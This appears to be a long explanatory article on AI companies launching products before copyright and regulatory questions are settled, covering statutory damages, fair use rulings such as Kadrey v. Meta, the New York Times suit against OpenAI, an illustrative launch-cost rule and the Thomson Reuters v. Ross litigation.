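# Launching AI products before the legal questions are settled: the "move fast and break things" strategy and its costs in copyright and regulated markets

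## The legal penalties an AI product launch can meet

Many companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images, music or video on request) have released products before it was settled whether those products were legal. Some trained their models on books, news articles, songs and films they had copied without licences. Others offered services in fields such as health and law, where sellers normally need clearance. These companies expected to deal with legal claims afterwards. Here, this approach is called "launch first", and its opposite, "permission first", means getting licences or the regulator's approval before release.

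People often describe the launch-first strategy with an old Facebook motto, "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, told investors in a letter accompanying Facebook's 2012 stock market filing that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. The things Facebook broke were mostly its own. An engineer shipped code early, a page stopped working, and another engineer repaired it. In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infrastructure" because he had concluded that the time spent on repairs was slowing the company down.

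When a product launch may break the law, the loss falls on someone outside the company, such as a novelist or a patient, who never agreed to the risk. The company cannot always undo the violation. Copyright infringement is complete once the copy exists, so withdrawing the product later does not cancel liability for copies already made. However, it is often unclear whether the company has broken the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed novels in the United States has either infringed copyright or made lawful use of an exception to it, and judges may need years to decide which.

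### Later enforcement and prior approval

Under later enforcement, a company may sell its product immediately and faces penalties afterwards if the product turns out to be unlawful. US copyright works this way. No federal office licenses AI training, and a court considers the matter only when a copyright owner files a complaint. Most US consumer protection law works the same way, except that a regulator brings the case.

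Where a product needs approval before sale, selling it without approval is itself an offence, even if the product works and harms no one. In medicine, the usual example, a company that markets software in the US to diagnose or treat a disease may first need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear it as a medical device. The FDA looks largely at what the seller claims the product is for, so a chatbot that falls outside the device rules as a general assistant can come under them if it is marketed as a treatment for depression.

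If the law is enforced only after launch, a launch-first company can argue that its product is legal, may turn out to be right, and earns revenue while it waits. If the product needs approval before sale, the company has much less to argue, because the regulator needs to prove only that it sold the product without clearance. In practice regulators have limited staff and often begin with a warning letter, so the approval rule is harsher on paper than what most small companies experience.

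### The penalties

In US copyright cases, companies most fear statutory damages, which a rightsholder can collect without proving any loss. Section 504 of the Copyright Act sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning that the company knew it was infringing or was reckless about it. Damages are counted per work, however many copies are made of each. AI training is therefore among the most heavily penalized kinds of copying, because it uses so many different works. A developer who infringes the copyright in a million novels by copying each one once owes at least $750 million.

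Rightsholders can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. Everyone else has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits, which is hard when a book is one of millions in a training set. Film studios, record labels and large publishers routinely register their works, but many photographers, bloggers and foreign authors do not. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this requirement by suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids the intentional removal of copyright notices and author credits. Damages under that provision range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and courts have generally not required registration.

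An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can hurt a company more than damages, since a judge can issue a temporary one while the case is still running. But a plaintiff must first show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not make good later. Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO asked a California court to bar Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, from training on their song lyrics. They argued that Anthropic was shrinking the market for lyric licences, but Judge Eumi Lee found no irreparable harm, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*. Brittain (2025) reported Lee's reply that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training needs a licence. Under that reasoning, the legal uncertainty that a launch-first company exploits also makes it harder for rightsholders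 to stop the company while the case is running.

At the end of a case, a US court can order the destruction of infringing copies. A company can comply for a training set by deleting the files. Applying such an order to a trained model is harder, because the model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and the two sides dispute whether those numbers contain copies. None of the US fair use rulings up to December 2026 has led to an order to destroy a model.

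The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also obtained model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled customers about face recognition, agreed in a settlement to delete the models it had trained on their pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. These cases rest on privacy and deception, so a novelist or a newspaper cannot seek the same remedy under copyright law. The models were also small. Deleting a leading language model would destroy a far larger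 investment, so the threat is more serious but perhaps less likely to be carried out.

European regulators mostly penalize companies with fines, and they tie the maximum to turnover, meaning a company's worldwide annual revenue. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI and 3% for breaches by the makers of general-purpose models. A company with €1 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €40 million under the GDPR, and one with €50 billion up to €2 billion, although regulators rarely come near these limits.

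A national block shuts a company out of a market. Data protection authorities can forbid a company to process residents' data, which in effect closes an online chatbot in that country. Italy's authority did this to ChatGPT in 2023. Elsewhere, a ministry or court may order internet providers to cut off access. A block can take effect within days, long before authorities set a fine.

### The four fair use factors

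In the US, most of the copyright penalties above depend on whether AI training is fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, and the defendant has to prove it. A judge weighs four factors together, with no fixed formula. Suppose, for example, that a start-up called Trellis copies forty years of issues from a gardening magazine's website and trains a chatbot on them to answer questions about plants.

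The judge considers the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of repeating the old one. Trellis sells subscriptions, which counts against it. Trellis will argue that the magazine printed its articles for people to read, whereas Trellis used them to extract patterns of language and produce new answers. The magazine will reply that both products tell gardeners when to prune roses. It would probably cite *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the licensing of an Andy Warhol portrait for much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, relies on that ruling in its brief against OpenAI and argues that even a transformative purpose does not settle the case.

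The nature of the copied work matters less. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, so Trellis is safer copying the magazine's planting calendars than its personal essays.

Trellis copied entire works, which looks bad. But courts have allowed this where the purpose required it and little of the text reached the public. Google scanned entire books for its search service, showed users only snippets, and won in the federal appeals court in New York in 2015. Much would depend on whether the Trellis chatbot prints whole articles on request.

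The remaining factor is the effect on the market. Readers may cancel their subscriptions because the chatbot answers their questions, or the magazine might have been able to sell a training licence, as a rival has. Under a newer theory, market dilution, Trellis's customers might generate thousands of cheap gardening guides that copy none of the magazine's sentences but together crowd it out of the market. If subscriptions have held steady and nobody buys training licences, Trellis has a good chance. If the magazine can show cancellations and a signed licence with another AI company, Trellis probably loses, even though the copying is the same. Angela Dunning, a lawyer who represented Meta, said in Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* that she expects much of the remaining litigation to be about this factor.

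### US case law in December 2026

No US appeals court has yet ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use. The closest ruling is from the Third Circuit, where Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, upheld a decision against a legal research start-up whose tool was not generative. Two trial judges in California have ruled on generative models, both in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models.

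Meta's victory is narrow. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Chhabria found the training highly transformative and said the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had no evidence of it. The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued. In *AI Copyright*, the law professor Contreras (2026) sums up Chhabria's view as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. Better-prepared plaintiffs could well get a different result from the same judge.

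Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues, mainly market harm. Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since that too produces competing books. Judge Chhabria thought the comparison poor because no schoolchild can produce endless competing works at almost no cost. The judges also differ on pirated sources. Alsup held that building a pirated library needed its own justification, whereas Chhabria judged the downloading by the training it served. The *Kadrey* authors wanted an early appeal on whether piracy for training is infringement in itself. According to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*, Chhabria called the question difficult but refused because a final judgment was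 not far off.

Neither California ruling dealt with a model that reproduces protected text for its users, but the lyrics case against Anthropic may. At a hearing on October 21, 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she had called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not pin down which kinds of output were at issue. Film studios are suing the image generator Midjourney, and Getty Images is suing Stability AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 113 suits in May, including some that had ended, and Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counted eight new ones in November.

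The pending case with the highest stakes is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar suits were sent together to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute.

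OpenAI argues that its models almost never reproduce their training text. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, drew partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, recovering under 4.4% of each on average. OpenAI compares this with the 16% that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in the Google Books case, which Google won.

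These figures help OpenAI on how much of the publishers' text reaches the public, but they do little to answer the publishers' main complaint, that a chatbot's answer can replace an article without copying a sentence from it. OpenAI's response relies on the economist Avi Goldfarb, who found no effect of ChatGPT adoption on visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers cite Microsoft's own records of falling click-through rates in its Copilot assistant, but the figures are redacted in the public filing. They also argue that AI-generated articles dilute the market for their work, calculating that a million news-style articles of 500 words would cost about $6,800 to generate. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the publishers say the California rulings do not help OpenAI, because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed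 with their books. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI.

The publishers want statutory damages counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles dated from 1928 to 2024. If every article qualifies, the minimum of $750 each comes to about $4.5 billion. A daily paper would have printed roughly 35,000 issues over the same years, for a minimum of about $26 million.

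OpenAI also argues that the Times gave it an implied licence for some of the copies made by its Browse feature, which fetches web pages while answering a question. A website can block this with two lines in a file called robots.txt. Times staff discussed OpenAI's announcement of the feature in April 2023, but the paper did not fully block the browsing agent until April 2024, and OpenAI says the licence covers the copies made in between. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Stein admitted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 but had not ruled by early December, and any trial would come in 2027 at the earliest.

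### The European opt-out

In the European Union, the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of. A Hamburg appeals court has held that an image dataset made by the nonprofit LAION falls within the mining rules (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). But on November 11, 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German music royalty society, which has also sued the music generator Suno (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*, 2025). The court found that OpenAI's models themselves contained the song lyrics, since ChatGPT could reproduce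 them. If US judges took the same view, a trained model could count as an infringing copy, and a court could order its destruction.

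## The arguments for and against launching first

In 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told students at Stanford University that if the US government banned the video app TikTok, they should have an AI model write a copy of it, "steal all the music", release the copy, and try something different if it had not gone viral within an hour. He then qualified this, saying "I was not arguing that you should illegally steal everybody's music," according to *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He said a Silicon Valley entrepreneur would see whether the product took off and then hire lawyers to clean up the mess, and that the stolen content would not matter if nobody used the product. The video of the talk was later taken down at his request.

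In the transcript published as Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, Schmidt had already argued that "time matters a lot" because AI systems have network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. He contrasts this with the rivalry between Coke and Pepsi, which can go on slowly for decades.

### The decision as a rule

Schmidt's advice weighs a gain now against a legal bill later. A company that follows it should launch if

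V > p × d × (L + C)

V is what the company gains by launching now instead of later, and p is the chance that it loses in court. L is the payment it would then owe, and C is the cost of rebuilding the product without the disputed material. The discount d is below 1 because a dollar owed in four years costs a company less than a dollar owed today.

Trellis, the invented start-up, trained a gardening chatbot on a magazine's back issues. Negotiating a licence for a year before launch would cost it $20 million, mostly from customers who would settle on a rival. Its lawyers see a 40% chance of losing in court, in which case they expect it to pay $30 million and spend another $10 million rebuilding the chatbot. They expect a judgment in four years, and Trellis discounts future money at 15% a year, so the discount factor d is about 0.57. The expected legal cost is 0.4 × 0.57 × $40 million, or about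 $9.1 million. That is less than half the $20 million Trellis gains by not waiting, so it launches. On these figures it should launch even with an 85% chance of losing.

Schmidt's remark about products nobody uses further strengthens the case for launching first. Rightsholders seldom sue over a product that flops, so a company tends to face legal costs when it has revenue to pay them.

But the rule works with averages and leaves out defence costs, which a company has to pay as they come due. Suppose Trellis has $8 million in the bank, spends all its revenue on growth, and pays its lawyers $3 million a year. It runs out of money during the third year, before any judgment, even though it had a 60% chance of winning. Trellis may not be able to insure against these costs, since some insurers have begun to exclude AI claims.

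Lawsuits can outlast a small company. Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox in 2018 over songs that its customers had downloaded illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Cox could afford to litigate for eight years. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, was already "defunct" when a judge rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025).

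The rule can also make launching look riskier for founders than it is. A company with $8 million cannot pay $40 million, so if it goes bankrupt, the rightsholder bears the rest of the loss, and the founders normally lose no more than the company itself. Ng observed in *It's Time to Update Copyright for Generative AI* that start-ups often tolerate the risk of a lawsuit a few years away better than big companies do, because a start-up's survival is uncertain anyway.

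The rule also leaves out any harm that never leads to a payment. L is what Trellis would owe, which may have little to do with what the magazine lost. If the magazine never registered its issues, it cannot claim statutory damages, so L is smaller even though the magazine lost just as many readers. Harm to a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice but never sues adds nothing to the right-hand side.

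### What supporters say, and the replies

US federal courts do not answer hypothetical questions, so Trellis cannot ask a judge in advance whether its training would be fair use. A court can rule only after someone has made the copies and someone else has objected. *Hubble* (2025), a paper on how language models memorize their training text, assumed that litigation would settle whether training is legal.

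A test case, however, needs only a few works, not millions. Many suits also end without a ruling, and a settlement leaves the law unchanged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that thinks developers have the better legal argument, said the copyright suits were probably an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement talks.

An appeals court ruling may settle less than both sides hope. In September 2026 the Third Circuit called Ross's dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written from the rightsholders' side, argues that the court's reasoning reaches well beyond Ross. A developer can still answer that Ross's tool was not generative.

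Legislators could clarify the law without anyone breaking it. Ng proposed treating AI output as fair if its overlap with the training data stays under a set threshold, or creating a "safe harbor", a list of practices that would protect any company following them. He noted that Japan already explicitly permits training. The US Congress has passed nothing similar, so an American company in 2026 must still either license its training data or risk a lawsuit.

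Supporters also argue that licences are impractical. Trellis could telephone one magazine, but the developer of a general-purpose model copies works by millions of people, many of whom it could not identify. This argument is strong for web pages but weak for newspapers, record labels and film studios, which have licensing departments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) reported that OpenAI has signed licences with The Washington Post, Shutterstock and others while insisting that it does not need them. EFF worries that if such deals become compulsory, only wealthy companies could build AI. That seems right, though the cost of computing power already has the same effect.

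Early users can become political allies. Barry and Pollman (2016) coined the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Such a company enters a market by reading the rules in its own favor and tries to become "too big to ban" before officials respond. When they do respond, it gets its customers to lobby for it. In 2015, New York mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limits on the ride service Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed passengers a 25-minute wait, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds wrote to him, Uber hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the official's department to leave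 Uber's drivers alone.

Barry and Pollman thought this worked better on politicians than on judges, especially federal judges, who serve for life. That is a problem for AI companies, because federal judges apply US copyright law. Ross still tried a political argument in March 2026, telling the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It lost six months later. OpenAI, however, has won the Justice Department's support against The New York Times.

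Popularity is also poor evidence that the old law was bad. Barry and Pollman imagine a town that relaxes its water pollution rules. Its voters may approve, because much of the dirty water flows past other cities. Most people who use a chatbot have not written a novel, so their support for the company is weak evidence about the harm to novelists. Companies also tend to win laws that suit them. After Tesla fought New Jersey's ban on direct car sales, the new law covered only makers of zero-emission vehicles that the state had licensed before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. An AI company with a hundred million users might likewise win an exemption that a newcomer could not qualify for.

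Competition is another argument for launching first. Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, told Bloomberg Law that the "entire industry changes every three months" and that he tries to make his lawyers accept that they will not get everything perfect. Courts take years to decide a case. If one company waits, another copies the same books, so waiting does not help the authors.

Opponents of launching first point to the position of the company that waited. It pays for licences, trains on less material and reaches the market later. If the courts then find training to be fair use, it has paid for something its rivals took for nothing. It gains only if they lose in court before it runs out of money. Waiting can also deter investors, and an early backer of the music generator Suno has said he probably would not have invested if it had started out with record-label deals. Competition therefore explains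 why each company launches first, but it does little to justify the practice, since the pressure comes from other companies doing the same thing. Quick enforcement against all of them would remove that pressure, but US copyright suits are slow and plaintiffs choose whom to sue.

### What opponents say, and the replies

The rebuilding cost C is hard to estimate, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one book from a trained model. A developer can delete its copy of the book and train the model to refuse requests for long passages, but the text may still be recoverable from the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make language models reproduce copyrighted books word for word. According to the paper, a developer could therefore be liable wherever it distributes such a model. Training in the United States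 would then offer little protection to a company that ships the model to a country with stricter rules.

Developers have two replies. The first is that US courts have been reluctant to treat a model as a copy. EFF recounts that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* dismissed as "nonsensical" the claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing works. The second is that developers replace their models every few months and can leave the disputed books out of the next one. The second reply works for a company whose disputed books are a small part of its training data, but Trellis trained on one magazine and would have no product without it.

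Internal messages create a separate danger. A company that applies the rule has to estimate p, and if it writes the estimate down, a plaintiff may obtain it during the lawsuit. A jury could take Trellis's estimate as evidence that it knew it was probably infringing. Wilfulness multiplies the maximum statutory damages by five. If L rises in proportion, from $30 million to $150 million, the expected cost rises from $9.1 million to about $36.5 million, and Trellis should have waited.

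A company that reasonably believes its copying is fair use has a good defence to wilfulness, and that belief is easy to defend while judges disagree. Messages about where the files came from are harder to explain away, because an engineer who writes that a book came from a pirate site is making a factual claim, not giving an opinion on unsettled law. Schmidt seems to have seen the general problem. Scraps from the Loft quotes him telling the students "do not quote me", and the interviewer reminding him that he is on camera. The risk of messages being used as evidence also gives staff a reason to stop putting their doubts in writing, which protects the company in court but leaves its managers less well informed.

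Opponents also argue that launching first weakens the rightsholder's bargaining position. Before launch, the gardening magazine could refuse to deal with Trellis, or sell a rival the exclusive right to train on its archive. Afterwards, Trellis already has the articles. The two sides can still negotiate over money, but if the magazine rejects an offer, it faces years of legal fees, and an injunction in the meantime is hard to get, as the previous section showed.

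Defenders of launching first reply that few publishers had anyone to sell training rights to before ChatGPT, and that launching first created the demand. EFF put the market for training licences at $2.5 billion and said that developers were making deals to stave off lawsuits. On this view, the launches left rightsholders better off. I think that is plausible for a large newspaper group, because a developer would pay to avoid its lawsuit. But the licensing market does not help a freelance photographer with unregistered pictures, because developers have little reason to offer a deal.

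### Google Books, YouTube, Napster and Uber

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their authors, who sued in 2005 and lost in 2015. The case is the best precedent for launching first, but it also shows that the strategy can lead to a decade of legal fees. The authors had warned that hackers might steal the complete scans, a point *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* discusses, but the court found Google's security good enough. If a model contains whole books, a developer that lets anyone download it cannot protect them in the same way.

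YouTube opened in 2005 and soon filled with television clips that its users had no right to upload. Viacom, a media company, sued for $1 billion in 2007 and settled in 2014. YouTube relied on a safe harbour in the DMCA. According to the Congressional Research Service, it protects sites that store users' material if they remove infringing items on request and have a policy of cutting off repeat offenders. The comparison with YouTube fails for AI training because developers choose and copy the training data themselves.

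Napster, a service for swapping music files, launched in 1999 and attracted tens of millions of users, but its popularity did not protect it in court. Record companies won an injunction, and Napster went bankrupt after it gave up trying to comply. A general-purpose chatbot is less likely to be shut down this way because it has many more lawful uses than Napster had. The risk is greater for a product that people use mainly because it imitates particular songs or films.

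Uber could choose which local governments to confront. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the suburbs, until the mayor felt surrounded. In Paris it paid its drivers' fines. A copyright defendant, however, faces one national statute, with damages that grow with every work copied. Uber's situation is closer to that of AI companies in law or therapy, where states set many of the rules. But the type of penalty matters in those fields, because L cannot include a prison sentence. Barry and Pollman note that some states treat running an unlicensed money transfer business as a felony, and that payment companies have been more careful as a result.

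### Dividing development into stages

A company may be able to reduce p without changing its product. *Break It Till You Make It* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that developers usually build a model in two stages. They pre-train it on a huge general dataset, which is expensive, and then fine-tune it for a particular task on a much smaller one. Legal scholars had proposed judging the training by what the finished system produces, a test that assumes one company does both stages.

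Yew and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that pre-trains a music generator on a large collection of recordings, including Ariana Grande's songs, fine-tunes it to complete melodies, and releases it. The system then produces a viral tune very similar to her "Thank U, Next". They think a court could quite plausibly find the company liable, because the product makes music that competes with hers.

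Two companies could instead split the work. Company A pre-trains a model that turns songs into lists of numbers describing their musical features, and sells access to it. Company B adds a layer that generates melodies and trains that layer only on music no longer protected by copyright. The finished system and the offending tune are the same as before, but A can argue that it only analysed recordings and never made a song, and B can argue that it never used Grande's recordings. The stage that is easiest to defend may be the only one that used copyrighted music. Splitting the work can also limit the evidence against a developer, since a developer that has an outside firm collect the data can know less about what is in it.

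Grande could still try to hold A responsible for what B did. US law calls this secondary liability, and it is how the music industry beat Napster and a later file-sharing company, Grokster. Yew (2024) studied such cases in *Break It 'Til You Make It* to see how AI companies may limit their liability. In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed that route in the Cox case. It held that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough. Under that rule, A would probably not be liable for selling a general music model that has many uses.

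The ruling does not settle whether A infringed when it first copied the recordings. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* concludes that Cox probably doesn't affect the suits over training and mainly helps developers whose users misuse their tools. A's defence therefore depends on fair use. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, defends training as fair use but argues that courts must judge outputs separately, one use at a time. If judges agree, splitting the stages would leave most of the risk with B, which is likely to be the smaller company.

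The split may also be less clear than it looks. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), copyright problems cannot be confined to one link in the chain that produces an AI system, because one company's choice can change the liability of another far from it in the chain. If one company's model has memorized "Thank U, Next", for instance, another company that distributes the model may be distributing a copy of the song without knowing it. The Munich ruling against OpenAI lends some support to this view.

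Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose closing the loophole with a duty of care towards authors whose work is used in training. Developers of general-purpose models would have to monitor their training and test how other companies' products built on their models affect those authors. Courts could consider these efforts when weighing fair use. No US court has adopted the idea. The loophole is less useful to the largest developers for their own chatbots, because they pre-train, fine-tune and release these themselves, which leaves a plaintiff only one company to sue.

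## Ross Intelligence: a legal research startup sued by Thomson Reuters

Ross Intelligence, which sold a search engine for lawyers, closed more than five years before an appeals court decided that it had infringed copyright. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded the company after entering an IBM competition to apply the Watson computer to a problem in any industry. A lawyer could ask Ross's engine a question in ordinary words, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for a worn carpet, and it replied with passages from about ten million court opinions. Anyone may copy these opinions because US law gives judges no copyright in them. The engine wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative AI.

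Ross competed with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which summarize the points of law in a court opinion, usually in no more than 800 characters each. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarizes. The opinions are free to copy, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

### How Ross trained its search engine

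The engine had to learn which passages answer which questions, so Ross needed thousands of questions with graded answers. Englund and Marino (2025) recount in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* that Ross first asked for a licence to Westlaw's content from Thomson Reuters, which refused. Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from opinions, and the writers graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

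Headnotes made these memos much quicker to write. If a headnote said, for example, that a landlord may not deduct ordinary wear and tear from a deposit, the memo writer could turn it into a question and use the passage Westlaw's editors had linked to it as the "great" answer. According to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), LegalEase also used a text-scraping bot for a time. Ross converted the finished memos into numbers and used them to train its program to recognize good answers.

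Thomson Reuters said the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. Ross admitted the headnotes' influence but said that lawyers had drafted the questions.

Ross's staff also tried to get into Westlaw themselves. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a footnote in the appeal ruling about these attempts. Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account without revealing that he worked for a competitor. The appeals judges said that if good faith still matters in fair use, this conduct counted against Ross.

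### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in May 2020, alleging copyright infringement and interference with its contracts. Ross stopped operating in January 2021 and blamed the cost of defending the suit (Ambrogi, 2025, *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights*). No judge had yet ruled on fair use, and Thomson Reuters continued to seek damages from the closed company.

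On September 25, 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left the main questions to a jury. According to Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, these were whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, but he rejected Ross's argument that it had taken too small a part of Westlaw to infringe. Ross's defence was good enough for a trial, but by then the company had been closed for more than two and a half years.

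In August 2024, days before the trial was due to start, Bibas postponed it and invited both sides to argue the questions again. On February 11, 2025, he ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. "Wisdom does not always find me," Bibas (2025) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, explaining why he was revising his own opinion. According to the ABA Journal, he compared a headnote editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing which parts of the marble to cut away.

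Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, where the questions differed significantly from the text of the opinions. Bibas reviewed these, and his ruling covered the 2,243 for which he found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Thomson Reuters maintained that all 25,000 memos contained copies. Bibas left the other headnotes for trial, along with the question of whether some of the copyrights had expired.

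Ross then asked the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, to hear an appeal before trial. In its petition, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it had trained on only 0.076% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes (roughly 21,000) and that its answers contained no Westlaw content. At the hearing on June 11, 2026, the judges spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). They ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29. Unless Ross obtains further review, the remaining issues, including damages, go back to the trial court.

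The damages may be small. The Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work when a court sets statutory damages. If the court treats Westlaw as one compilation, Thomson Reuters could collect no more than $150,000 for all 2,243 headnotes, even if the infringement was wilful. If each headnote counts separately, the minimum is about $1.7 million. Thomson Reuters can instead claim its actual losses and Ross's profits, but Ross closed in 2021 and may not be able to pay much.

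For a start-up as small as Ross, the cost of litigation was probably more important than the chance of losing. A judge once thought Ross's defence was fit for a jury, but the company would have been out of business even if the jury had agreed with it. Ross left the market without Thomson Reuters needing an injunction or a judgment. Ross had a reason to blame the lawsuit for its closure, and start-ups fail for many other reasons, but a suit still unfinished after six years would have been a heavy burden for any small company.

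### The appeals court's reasoning

Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the three judges, treated the appeal as a dispute between two competing research services, though Ross had presented it as a case about the future of AI in law. Ross no longer denied that its contractors had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did. The remaining questions were whether copyright protects the headnotes and whether the copying was fair use.

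Copyright law requires very little creativity. The editors had to choose which point of law each headnote would summarize, which facts to include, and how to word it so that it made sense on its own. Jacobs (2026), in *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, quotes the judge's conclusion that these choices show the "requisite minimal 'creative spark.'" The court did not decide whether a headnote that copies a judge's sentence word for word would qualify for copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that.

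Ross's main fair use argument was that its customers never saw the headnotes, because it used them only to train a program, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But they called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helps lawyers find relevant law, which is also what lawyers use Westlaw's headnotes for. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

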